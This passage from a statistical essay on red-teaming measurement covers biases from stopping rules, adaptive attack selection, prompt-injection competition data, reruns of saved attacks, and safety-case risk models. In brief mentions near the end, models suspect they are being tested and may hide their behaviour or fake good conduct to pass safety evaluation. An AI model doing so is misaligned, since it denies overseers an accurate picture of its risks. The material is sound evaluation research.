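Random assignment does not prevent the problem. Suppose a safeguard halves everyone's chance of success, to 25% for experts and 2.5% for novices. With a fixed number of attempts, the overall rate would halve, from 27.5% to 13.75%. Under the stopping rule, the pooled rate falls by only about a third, from 14% to 9.2%. Experts now make 3.8 attempts on average instead of 2.0, so they account for a larger share of all attempts, which hides part of the safeguard's effect. The share of testers who succeed within ten tries falls from 70% to 58%, and this comparison is sound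 because its denominator is the number of people assigned.

### Effort that follows success

Testers also choose which methods of attack to try, and they tend to return to those that have worked. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that, under certain conditions, this makes each method look less effective on average than it is, although one might expect the opposite.

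Their theorem concerns a rule that chooses among several options for a fixed number of rounds. In red teaming, the options might be methods of attack, each with a fixed success rate. The rule must meet two conditions:

- Exploit: if the rule would choose a method given its record so far, it would also choose that method given a better average from the same number of tries, with everything else the same.
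- Independence of irrelevant options: when the rule does not choose a method, that method's results have no influence on which of the others it chooses.

If μ is a method's true success rate and X̄ is its observed rate at the end, then

E[X̄] ≤ μ

for every method. The two are equal only if the number of tries a method gets doesn't depend on its own results.

The reason is that early results affect how often a method is tried again. A method that starts with lucky successes gets more tries, which pull its average back towards the truth, but one that starts with unlucky failures gets few further tries, so its average stays too low.

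Nie and colleagues illustrate this with two options and three rounds. The rule tries each option once, then gives the third try to the one that did better, or to option 1 if they tied. Suppose method 1 truly works 60% of the time and method 2 works 20% of the time. Method 2 gets a second try only if it succeeded and method 1 failed. The second try then lowers its average from a perfect 100% to an expected 60%. If method 2 starts with a failure, it never gets a chance to recover. Its expected observed rate is

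0.2 × 0.6 × 100% + 0.2 × 0.4 × 60% = 16.8%

and a similar calculation gives 57.6% for method 1. Both figures are below the true rates. Yet the share of all three tries that succeed is 45.6% on average, higher than the 40% that an even split would give, because the third try usually goes to the better method. Following early success therefore lowers the expected rate for each method while raising the campaign's overall rate.

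Shin and colleagues object that the title of Nie and colleagues' paper could mislead people who analyse such data, because the theorem covers only an option chosen in advance and a number of rounds fixed in advance. They show that the bias in an option's observed rate is

−Cov(observed rate, number of tries) / E[number of tries]

If testers try more after they succeed, high observed rates go with many tries, so the covariance is positive and the bias is downward. The bias is upward when testers stop at their first success, because high observed rates then come from few tries. This upward bias is why the experts in the stopping example averaged a 69% success rate.

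Reporting only the most successful method also biases the rate upward. If a team tries 20 methods 100 times each, and every method has a true success rate of 5%, the highest observed rate will average about 9%. Red-teamers often shift their effort, stop when they find something and report their best method, all in the same campaign. The net bias can then be upward or downward, so a published rate isn't necessarily conservative just because effort followed success.

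The downward bias is usually modest in a large campaign. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) calculates its size for a family of common selection rules. For an option that is clearly worse than the best, the bias soon becomes small compared with the standard error. It matters much more when several options tie for best. In that case, under one standard rule, going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 tries reduces the ratio of bias to standard error by only about 30%.

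A much larger problem is that a directed search measures how often its own prompts succeed. When Zhang and colleagues tested Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 on a fixed set of prompts, failure rates ranged from 0% to 5.5% across seven judges. In adaptive runs with 49 combinations of test-writing model and judge, the rates ranged from 8% to 77%. The adaptive runs involved both choosing where to look and writing new prompts, so the increase doesn't come from sampling alone. Zhang and colleagues state that their rates describe what the search found and do not estimate how common failures are in deployment.

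The judge also affects an adaptive search, because its verdicts determine what the program tests next. Claude and Gemini, as judges, both found a 4.1% failure rate on the fixed prompts. When GPT-5.5 wrote the tests, the run judged by Claude ended at 27.7% and the one judged by Gemini at 77.0%. The two judges may disagree more about difficult cases, but a lenient or strict verdict early in a run can also change which tests follow.

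When an attacker adapts to the system's responses, its attacks may become less varied as they become more successful. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an automated attacker three times, rewarding it only for success. Its success rate rose by 58–81 percentage points, while the variety of its attacks on each goal fell by 37–39%. Tava decided to stop training after seeing that variety had fallen below the study's threshold, and partly because of budget, so treats the confidence intervals as nominal. But the decline was large and appeared in all three runs, so the decision to stop is unlikely to explain it.

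### Attempts, submissions and unjudged responses

All of these influences were present in Gray Swan's 2026 competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, where the success rate was 3.2% per attempt and 12.8% per submission. Participants saw the model's response before submitting, so the model influenced which attempts were included in the 12.8% figure. A model whose failures are easy to recognise could have a high rate per submission simply because participants seldom submit unsuccessful attacks on it.

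Dividing by attempts avoids this selection, but it counts all 203,954 attempts that participants did not submit as failures, even though nobody judged them. If 1% of them had succeeded, the overall rate would be 3.9% rather than 3.2%. Judging a random sample of the unsubmitted attempts would show how large this error is.

Each participant had a random default model but could switch freely, so the published rates lose the benefit of randomisation. Organisers could keep that benefit by grouping participants by their default model and comparing the groups, whichever models people attacked. That comparison would be fair but probably imprecise, because many people would have spent most of their time on other models.

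Dziemian and colleagues report 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, slightly below the average of about 21,000 per model, so participants did not simply concentrate on the easiest target. Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust, received only 12,000, perhaps because people gave up on it sooner. If those who left were mostly novices, the success rate for Opus comes disproportionately from experts and overstates how often an average participant would succeed. If they were mostly experts seeking easier successes elsewhere, the rate understates how often an average participant would succeed. The number of different attackers, which was similar for most models, doesn't show which of these happened.

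The 50 most active people also accounted for about 88% of the activity. They averaged roughly 4,800 attempts each, while the other 414 averaged about 80. The 3.2% therefore mostly reflects those 50 people's attempts and the models and scenarios they kept returning to.

The organisers removed a repeated attack only when the same text was used against the same model in the same scenario, so an attack with one word changed counted as a new attempt. The largest family of near-identical successful attacks contained 63, all from one participant, and they worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. All 63 are real successes, but they provide much less evidence than 63 independent discoveries would about how easily other people could find a working attack.

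### Attacks kept because they worked

After a campaign, organisers often save the successful attacks and use them to test other models. Dziemian and colleagues saved 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each combination of model and scenario. They reran these against the 13 original models and two others, using a slightly smaller set for models that could not process images.

The ranking changed in the rerun. Gemini 2.5 Pro had by far the highest attack success rate in the competition, at 8.5%. In the rerun, the saved attacks worked on it 45% of the time, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL and 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Claude Opus 4.5 remained the most robust, at 2.5%. The limit of nine attacks may explain part of the change, because it stopped scenarios where the model operated a screen and mouse, on which Gemini did especially badly, from dominating the set.

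The rerun rates depend heavily on which models the saved attacks came from. The set includes 344 attacks that had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 44 of the more transferable attacks that had worked on Opus. At least half of those 44 worked on Opus again, so they must account for about a third or more of the roughly 67 successes against Opus, despite making up only 1.6% of the set. Weighting every source model equally would have put the rate for Opus at about 5% or more, at least double the reported figure.

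Dziemian and colleagues did not exclude the attacks that had originally succeeded against the model under test, which puts models that supplied attacks at a disadvantage compared with newcomers. Attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which supplied 344 of them, and 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, which supplied none. Most of the improvement on this set appears to be real, because even if all 344 of the older model's own attacks had worked again, the other models' attacks would still have succeeded against it about 37% of the time. The result doesn't show how Gemini 3 Pro would do against people searching for its own weaknesses, because nobody in the competition had attacked it.

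The 2025 Challenge, which covered 22 models and 44 scenarios, produced a similar set. Its organisers first applied a stricter judge, which should remove some attacks that had only appeared to succeed. They then kept up to five attacks for each combination of model and scenario. This gave 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840, so nearly every combination had all five. A robust model therefore contributed almost as many attacks as a weak one, unlike in the 2026 set.

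According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, a single attack from this set made models misbehave in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten attacks per scenario, the figure approached 100% for most models. In the Challenge, only about 3.4% of attempts had succeeded. The higher rates are a reasonable guide to what someone with a stock of proven attacks could do, but they greatly overstate how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were also vulnerable, although neither had been tested in the Challenge, so the results do not depend on testing a model with attacks that had already worked on it.

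### Why proven attacks fail the second time

Models respond with some randomness, so an attack may succeed once by luck. Suppose 90% of attacks work 2% of the time and 10% work half the time. On a first run, 6.8% of all attacks succeed. If the organisers keep those and run them again on the same model, the share that succeed is

(0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.5²) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 37%

The success rate of the saved attacks has fallen from 100% to 37%, although neither the model nor the attacks have changed. This is regression to the mean. The attacks were saved because they succeeded in the first run, but many succeeded partly by luck and failed when they were run again.

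A developer who changes the safeguard between the two runs could easily credit the change with the whole drop. If the change halves every attack's chance of success, the saved attacks will work about 19% of the time, which looks like an 81% reduction from the original 100%. The right comparison is with the 37% success rate the developer would have seen by rerunning the attacks on the old version.

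A developer who tests repairs only on saved attacks that worked before would also miss much of the remaining risk. In this example, attacks that failed on the first run succeed only 4.6% of the time on the second, but there are so many of them that they produce 63% of all second-run successes.

The repeat rate equals E[p²]/E[p], where p is an attack's chance of success. If all attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had the same 0.5% chance, only about one success in 200 would repeat. At least half of the saved successes did, so a few attacks must work reliably while nearly all the rest hardly ever work. An attacker who obtains one of the reliable attacks is therefore much more dangerous than the average success rate of 0.5% suggests.

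### Users who copy, adapt or lose access

Reliable attacks matter more after release, when people can share them. Sharing makes one person's result depend on what others do, a problem statisticians call interference.

Suppose 1,000 people attack a product in a month. Ten are experts, each with a 10% chance of finding a working attack, and the other 990 have no chance on their own. If everyone works alone, the expected number of successes is one, or 0.1% of the attackers. Now suppose that anyone who finds an attack posts it online, that half of the others copy it, and that it works for 40% of those who do. There is a 65% chance that at least one expert finds an attack, and in that case about 198 others succeed. The expected success rate rises from 0.1% to about 13%, although neither the attackers' skill nor the safeguard has changed.

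The success rate also varies widely around this average. In about a third of months nobody succeeds, and in the others roughly a fifth of all attackers do. With ten times as many people and the same mix, a discovery is almost certain each month, and the expected rate rises to about 20%. Reweighting cannot correct for this, because the two populations differ in size and not in the kinds of people in them. A campaign that keeps its testers apart estimates the 0.1%. Letting them talk to each other comes closer to real use, but the campaign still has far fewer people who could make the first discovery.

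The 2026 competition offers some evidence that participants reused attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found sharp increases in successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 at about the time that participants discovered attacks that worked widely. They caution that participants may have arrived at similar attacks independently because of shared knowledge of techniques. Prizes also give participants a reason to keep discoveries to themselves, and ordinary users may not have such a reason.

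Companies respond to attacks by banning accounts, which changes the eligible population and can make a success rate misleading. Suppose 1,000 attackers each make one attempt per week. The 100 skilled ones succeed 30% of the time and the 900 clumsy ones 2% of the time, which gives 48 successes, or 4.8%. The company then bans 80% of the clumsy attackers, whom it detects easily, and 20% of the skilled ones. The following week there are about 28 successes in 260 attempts. Successes have fallen by more than 40%, but the success rate has more than doubled, to 10.6%.

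A company that judged the bans by the success rate would wrongly conclude that they had made things worse. If it studied only its remaining users, it could overestimate how much the bans had helped, because some banned attackers may return under other names or move to a competitor. Those attackers have left the eligible population but still belong to the target population of anyone worried about misuse.

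Publishing a result can change the population too. Researchers call a prediction performative when people's reactions to it change what it was meant to predict. A low attack success rate may persuade a company to open its model to many more users, or attract attackers who want to be the first to break it. A high rate may lead the developer to repair the weakness before most attackers find it. In either case, a rate that was right when the campaign ended may soon become wrong because people reacted to it.

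Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the attacks on its own models from their competition, and published 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that had not worked on any closed model. The organisers of the 2025 Challenge planned to keep their attack set private to prevent misuse and to stop developers from tuning their models to it. If a developer has trained a new model on the attacks that beat its predecessor, a lower success rate on those attacks may mean only that the model has learned to resist them. To find out whether the model is harder to attack in general, testers have to look for new attacks.

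## Study designs and analyses that support a wider claim

Organisers can prevent much of this selection by deciding, before the first attempt, who will attack which system and how many times. These designs need the fewest assumptions because organisers control the selection and do not have to reconstruct it afterwards.

### Designing the sample

A company that runs its own model has a list of eligible users in its account records and can invite people from it at random. In the worked example, 300 experienced testers and 100 novices gave a weighted estimate with a standard error of 6.1 points. The standard error would have been about 3.3 points with 30 experienced testers and 370 novices, which is much closer to the mix among eligible users.

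People invited at random can still decline. The developer could randomly select a few of those who declined and offer them much more money. If those who then agree get similar results to the people who accepted at once, refusals are less likely to have skewed the findings, though the most reluctant people will still be missing.

Goals also need a list to draw from. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, recommends that red-teamers first write a test specification that sets out the categories of attack, the minimum number of items in each, the spread of difficulty and the rules for judging success. Organisers can then draw goals at random within each category. More goals usually help more than more attempts at the same goals. If the chance of success averages 5% across goals, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 4,000 attempts spread over 40 goals give a standard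 error of 1.6 points, while the same number over 400 goals gives 0.6.

A stricter design than the Gray Swan competition's would give each tester a random sequence of models and goals, with ten attempts at each whether or not an earlier one succeeded. Practice would then raise success rates against every model about equally, and testers could not leave a hard target for an easier one. Fixing the number of attempts would also prevent the distortion caused by stopping at the first success.

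Assigning targets to testers makes a campaign less realistic, since no attacker carries on for the sake of a balanced sample. Organisers could run the campaign in two stages, first with assigned targets and then with testers free to choose their own. The success rates would come from the first stage and most of the flaws from the second. In both stages, organisers should log every attempt, including those that testers abandon or never submit, along with the time, the model version and the settings. Without that log, nobody can later calculate a rate with a different denominator.

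The most expensive design is to repeat the whole campaign with new testers and new goals. Suppose five campaigns of 10,000 attempts each produce success rates of 2%, 3%, 5%, 6% and 9%. Pooling the attempts gives a 95% confidence interval from 4.8% to 5.2%. Treating each campaign as one observation gives 1.6% to 8.4%, which is the right interval for a claim about such campaigns in general. Repetition does not remove a bias that all the teams share, so five teams from the same hacking forum may agree closely even if they are very different from the eligible users.

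### Correcting for tests chosen on purpose

Random sampling can be wasteful when most attacks fail and expert judges are expensive. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, describe a way to concentrate on the most informative tests and then correct for having done so. They developed it for image classifiers and similar models, but a red-teamer with thousands of prompts and a few expert judges has the same problem. The procedure has five steps:

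1. Train a second model, the surrogate, to predict how badly the system will do on each untested item.
2. Draw an item at random, giving items with worse predictions a higher chance.
3. Test it, have an expert judge the result, and record the chance that the item had of being drawn.
4. Update the surrogate with the new result and repeat until the budget runs out.
5. Average the results, giving less weight to items that had a high chance of being drawn.

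For a pool of N items and a budget of M tests, the estimate is

R̂ = (1/M) Σ vₘLₘ

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1]

where Lₘ is the result of test number m (here 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failure) and qₘ is the chance that the procedure would choose that item at that point. If every remaining item is equally likely, the bracket is zero and every weight is 1.

A pool of four prompts illustrates the correction. Only prompt A succeeds against the model, so the true success rate is 25%. The budget covers two tests, and the surrogate's risk score for A is twice its score for each of the others. A therefore has a 40% chance of being tested first and, if it is not, a 50% chance of being tested second.

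| When A is tested | Probability | Plain average | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Second | 30% | 50% | 33.3% |
| Never | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Average over all outcomes | | 35% | 25% |

The plain average is 10 points too high because the procedure is more likely to select the prompt that works. The weighted estimate is right on average, and its standard deviation is about 16 points, compared with 25 for an estimate from a simple random sample of two prompts. This improvement depends on the surrogate being right about A. If it had rated A as safe, the weighted estimate would still be right on average but would vary more.

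The correction needs every attack in the pool to have some chance of selection (positivity), which fails if a program always picks the most promising one. Very small chances make the estimate unstable, because one surprising success then gets an enormous weight. Stanford AIMS Lab describes capping the weights, which makes the estimate more stable but biases it. Alternatively, a red-teamer can keep every weight at or below 2 by tossing a coin before each test, using the surrogate to choose on heads and picking at random from the remaining pool on tails.

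Kossen and colleagues' method, active testing, suits automated campaigns because a program can record how likely it was to select each prompt, whereas nobody knows how likely a human tester was to think of a particular one. The estimate applies only to the pool of prompts the program selects from. If a company fills the pool with random prompts from real traffic, the method estimates the success rate in that traffic, but if it uses attacks saved from an earlier competition, the estimate covers only those attacks.

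Known probabilities also help with judging. Stanford AIMS Lab explains prediction-powered inference, in which an automated judge rates everything and people check a random part of it:

estimate = average automated verdict on all attempts + average of (human − automated verdict) on the checked attempts

Suppose an automated judge marks 6% of 10,000 attempts as successes. Experts check a random 500 and find 20 successes, while the judge found 31 in the same sample. The judge's rate is therefore 2.2 points too high, and the corrected rate is 3.8%. If the judge was wrong on 15 of the 500, the standard error is 0.80 points, only slightly below the 0.88 points from the experts' verdicts alone. With a judge that was wrong on only three, it would be about 0.4 points. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) combines this correction with the weights for actively chosen tests, and provides confidence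 intervals that become accurate as the number of tests grows.

### Intervals after an adaptive campaign

An ordinary 95% confidence interval may contain the true value less than 95% of the time if earlier results influenced what the organisers tested next. *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (Cho, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) compares three remedies that make different assumptions about how each test was chosen.

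Reweighting the results can make the usual formula valid again, but only if every option has some chance of selection at every step. This excludes a campaign that tries two attack methods equally often at first and then uses only the better one. "Anytime-valid" intervals allow any selection rule, but they are wider.

Cho and colleagues propose simulating the campaign to get an interval for one method's success rate. The analyst picks a candidate value, such as 5%, and simulates the campaign many times with that value, using the campaign's own selection rule. If the real campaign's success rate falls within the middle 95% of the simulated rates, 5% stays in the interval. The analyst repeats this for other candidate values.

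The simulation also needs success rates for the competing methods, because they affect how often the rule picks the method of interest. Cho and colleagues show that using the observed rates can give invalid intervals, even with two methods, so they deliberately set the competitors' rates somewhat too high. In tests on synthetic data and a survey experiment, their intervals were up to 50% narrower than existing approaches produced. The largest gains were for options that the selection rule had rarely picked, which in red teaming would be the methods that looked unpromising early on.

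This approach requires a known rule for selecting options and a fixed distribution of results for each option. A program attacking an unchanging model can meet both requirements, but people who learn as they go meet neither. An interval calculated from a public competition therefore needs either a design that controls participants' choices or an explicit assumption about those choices.

### When nobody knows how selection worked

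Most campaigns have volunteers whose reasons for joining nobody recorded. The organisers can still run a sensitivity analysis to work out how different the people who did not take part would have to be to change the conclusion. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* requires every study to include one.

In the worked example, the estimated effect of −15.25 points applied the novice testers' results to all eligible novices, nearly all of whom stayed out of the campaign. Let δ be the number of points by which the safeguard helps less with them than with the novices who took part. Then

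effect ≈ 0.05 × (−20) + 0.95 × (−15 + δ) = −15.25 + 0.95δ

The effect disappears only if δ is about 16, which would mean that the safeguard slightly helped the other novices to succeed. That is hard to believe, so the conclusion that the safeguard works is fairly safe. But if the developer needs a drop of at least 10 points to justify the safeguard, a δ of 5.5 is enough to overturn the decision. A δ that large is quite possible, since it was 10.5 in the earlier case where only 6% of the other novices would succeed without the safeguard.

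Worst-case bounds drop even the assumption about δ. The safeguard's effect on any group must lie between −100 and +100 points, so the organisers can insert these extremes for everyone they did not study. For 400 testers among 100,000 users, the resulting range runs from −99.7 to +99.5 points and is useless. Bounds become informative when the unknown group is small. Suppose the developer accepts the −15.25 points for 99% of eligible users, but the remaining 1% are of a type that it never tested. The effect is then between

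0.99 × (−15.25) − 1 = −16.1 points

and

0.99 × (−15.25) + 1 = −14.1 points

Sampling error adds far more uncertainty here than the missing type does. Allowing for both gives a range of about −28 to −2, almost the same as the interval for sampling error alone.

The conclusion changes if untested types of user can do much more damage than tested ones. The table shows how much harm per 100 users could change, ignoring sampling error, if each success by a tested type does one unit of harm.

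| Harm from one success by the untested type | Largest possible reduction | Opposite extreme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | −16.1 | −14.1 |
| 100 units | −115 | +85 |
| 10,000 units | −10,015 | +9,985 |

The range has no limit unless the harm one person can do is limited. The developer can remove the positive numbers by assuming that the safeguard never helps an attacker, and harm then falls by at least 15.1 units in every row. This assumption is reasonable for most safeguards. It is enough to decide whether to switch the safeguard on, but not whether to release the model, because harm with the safeguard on could still be anywhere from about 7 to 10,007 units per 100 users in the last row.

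Testing a few people of the type missing from the sample would help more than any calculation. If 30 of them attacked the model with the safeguard on and all failed, the 95% upper limit on their success rate would be about 10%, which would lower the top of the range to roughly 1,000 units. But the missing type may be people who intend serious harm, and they will not sign up for the test.

### From testers to attackers

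Developers who cannot recruit attackers can try to support a wider claim with results from the testers they have. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. One kind relies on the model being unable to do serious damage, and the other on measures that stop people from misusing a capable model.

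Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through the second kind for a hypothetical developer. The attackers in their case have little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and a red team of contractors and bug-bounty participants tries to get the model to answer them. The developer records how long each member takes to get a given number of answers, and adds time for the account bans that a real attacker would face.

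A mathematical model then converts time into risk. If attackers make a attempts a year and each success does damage D, the annual risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where p(t) is the chance of success after time t and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to spend. Safeguards enter the model only as a delay. If a novice with an unrestricted model needs r/Q days to make r useful requests, and getting past the safeguards takes another E(r) days, then

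p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unrestricted(r/Q)

In an example with invented numbers, 20 novices a year each try to cause a disaster. With an unrestricted model, half of them persist for 30 days, and each one who does has a 5% chance of success. The expected number of successes is 20 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5 a year. If the red team needs an extra 90 days to get past the safeguards, and only 1% of novices would persist for 120 days, the expected number falls to 20 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.01 a year. The developer compares this with the risk if nobody released the model.

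This argument requires testers who are at least as good as attackers at getting past safeguards, but they need not resemble attackers. An organiser can try to ensure that level of skill by hiring skilled people, paying them well for successes and giving them all the information an attacker would have. For Clymer and colleagues, the condition is that the red team is "more competent on average" than individual novices.

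However, the developer's estimate can be too low even if the condition holds on average. Suppose 95% of the novices above would need 200 extra days, which none of them would spend, while the other 5% already have a working attack and need no extra time. The average novice is then much slower than the red team, but half of the fast 5% will persist for 30 days, which gives 0.025 expected successes a year, two and a half times the developer's estimate. Clymer and colleagues partly allow for this by keeping a separate time curve for each red-team member, but the curves reflect this risk only if some member is as fast as the fastest novices.

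Several other assumptions are about things no red team can measure. The model treats attempts as independent and their number as fixed, but a published attack would help many people at once and might encourage others to try. In the model, AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, which leaves out the possibility that AI makes a successful attack more damaging. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can choose cautious values. A developer can do this more easily for skill, by hiring better testers, than for the number of attackers, where experts can only guess high.

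Clymer and colleagues address shared attacks by continuing to test after release. The red team watches for new attacks online, and the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation with example settings, risk crossed the acceptable threshold three months after an attack that defeated all the safeguards became available. The margin between the two periods depends on someone noticing the attack promptly and on the harm taking weeks or months to carry out. Clymer and colleagues say this kind of case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause serious damage.

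The case also assumes that the model behaves in testing as it will in use. In 2025 Clymer and colleagues argued that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. Later evidence that models often suspect they are being tested weakens that argument, but it does not show that they would help a novice build a weapon once they believed the test was over. Finally, the case covers only novices. Expert judgement has to rule out a serious increase in risk from anyone more skilled, so the calculation leaves out the untested 1% of the earlier example.

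Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. It still supports a wider claim better than a success rate alone, because a critic can see which number to dispute. If 5% of novices, rather than 1%, would persist for 120 days, the estimated risk is five times as high.

### What the EU code requires

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Providers of the most advanced models can follow a voluntary code of practice to meet their legal obligations. Its safety chapter (available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) commits those that follow the code to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

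The glossary in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines external validity as calibration good enough for results to serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the evaluation. Providers may show it by documenting the test environment, its diversity and how it differs from real conditions. The glossary lists many more examples for internal validity, including adequate sample sizes, statistical power, control of confounding and checks for bias among human judges.

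Documenting a difference is easier than estimating its effect on the result. A provider could report that its testers were all security professionals and its model had no tools, without estimating how much the success rate would change with other testers or with tools. Neither the definition nor the appendix on model evaluations requires a random sample of users, a stated target population or a range for untested people.

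The appendix is stricter about attackers. Evaluators must be at least as good as relevant misusers at drawing out what the model can do, and must match the tools and other software that customers will use with it. Providers must also test their safeguards under attack and consider how likely they are to become less effective. These requirements resemble the one-sided condition in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. They suit the catastrophic risks the chapter covers, but a provider could meet them in full without learning how often its ordinary customers get past the safeguards.

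The glossary defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and test conditions. Rerunning a saved set of attacks could meet that definition. A second campaign with new people and new goals would be a much harder test. Each of the five invented campaigns above might be reproducible by the glossary's definition, even though their success rates range from 2% to 9%.

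## Rare failures and the scale of deployment

Even if a company drew its testers and prompts at random from real use, it could learn very little from n tests about failures rarer than one in n. If a model fails once in 10,000 requests, a random sample of 520 requests has a 95% chance of containing no failures. At the same rate, a product that answers ten million requests a day would fail about 1,000 times a day.

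A clean test does establish an upper limit. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n. The 95% limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the earlier limits of 0.57% for 520 clean tests and 1.6% for Anthropic's 183 invited testers. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million clean tests.

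*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) raises the same problem for ordinary benchmarks, where the best models now score close to 100%. A model that is right 99.9% of the time fails 100 times as often as one that is right 99.999% of the time. But the first model would still get a perfect score on a 1,000-question test 37% of the time, so a perfect score is weak evidence that a model is as reliable as the second.

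### When a clean result is strong evidence

Kaur uses likelihood ratios to work out how much a clean result should reassure a developer. Suppose a model is either unsafe, with failure rate p_u, or acceptably safe, with half that rate, p_s. After n tests with no failures, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

and after exactly one failure they are multiplied by

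(p_u/p_s) × [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^(n − 1)

The table applies these formulas to a developer who starts out thinking that the two possibilities are equally likely, then runs 520 tests.

| Failure rate if unsafe | Failure rate if safe | Chance of unsafe after no failures | Chance of unsafe after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 0.25% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
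| 0.01% | 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

In the first row, a clean result is strong evidence of safety, because an unsafe model would have failed about five times. A single failure is also evidence of safety, but weaker. In the last row, the developer learns almost nothing from a clean result, while one failure doubles the odds that the model is unsafe. With 520 tests, the two results are equally strong evidence when the unsafe model's failure rate is about 0.13%. With 5,200 tests, that rate would be about 0.013%.

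These comparisons depend on the assumption that the safe model fails half as often as the unsafe one. If the unsafe model failed 0.1% of the time and the safe one 0.001%, one failure would raise the chance that the model is unsafe from 50% to 98%, but a test with no failures would lower it only to 37%. A developer therefore has to say which two failure rates a test is meant to distinguish.

How strong the evidence must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and initially considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The regulator then needs evidence that favours safety by 100 to 1 before approving release. If a safe model fails half as often as an unsafe one, that takes 915 tests without a failure when the unsafe model's failure rate is 1%, and about 92,000 when it is 0.01%.

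### Why an adaptive campaign counts as one trial

A red-teamer who sends 100 prompts, choosing each in light of the last response, has run one trial, not 100, because the prompts are not independent. Kaur counts a second trial only if a different tester, or a fresh run of a program, starts again and shares nothing with the first. Counting every prompt as a trial would make a failed campaign look far more reassuring than it is.

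One trial can still provide a lot of evidence. Suppose a campaign would find a serious failure in an unsafe model 90% of the time and in an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, because that result is nine times as likely with a safe model. With fixed prompts that cause failures 0.1% of the time in an unsafe model and 0.05% in a safe one, it would take about 4,400 tests without a failure to lower the odds as much.

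But the campaign has to distinguish unsafe models from safe ones. If it would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, finding nothing lowers the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of only 1.5. Five separate unsuccessful campaigns of this kind would provide slightly less evidence than a single unsuccessful campaign of the first kind. If the two success rates were equal, an unsuccessful campaign would provide no evidence, however skilled the testers were.

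A developer can estimate the 90% by running the campaign on a model known to have the flaw. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. The 10% is harder to estimate because it requires a model known to be acceptably safe. If the new model recognises the test (evaluation awareness) and hides its behaviour, but the flawed model does not, the 90% will be too high for the new model.

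### Tests that resemble each other

Fixed prompts can also fail to be independent, since benchmark writers often produce many versions of the same request. Suppose 520 prompts form 52 families of ten, and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1. The usual correction, called the design effect, is

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

The prompts then provide about as much information as 520/1.9 ≈ 274 independent ones. Using 274 in the rule of three would give a limit of 1.1%. Kaur warns against this shortcut because the design effect is an approximation for variance and does not give the exact chance of seeing no failures. A beta-binomial model, which lets each family have its own failure rate, gives a limit of about 0.8%, still well above the 0.57% for independent prompts.

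Several responses to the same prompt form a family too. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, but the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience, could be from 0.2% to 1.2%.

### Forecasting from near misses

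Jones and colleagues get more information from each test by estimating how close the model came to failing. A model may refuse two requests on the first try, yet have a one-in-a-billion chance of answering the first harmfully and a one-in-50 chance of answering the second harmfully. Jones and colleagues call this chance the elicitation probability. Their method uses the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of requests:

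1. Estimate the elicitation probability of every request in the test.
2. Take the ten highest.
3. Fit a curve to how quickly requests become rarer as the probability rises.
4. Extend the curve to the number of requests expected in deployment.

If Q(n) is the probability that only one request in n reaches or exceeds, the curve is a power law for its logarithm:

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−c)

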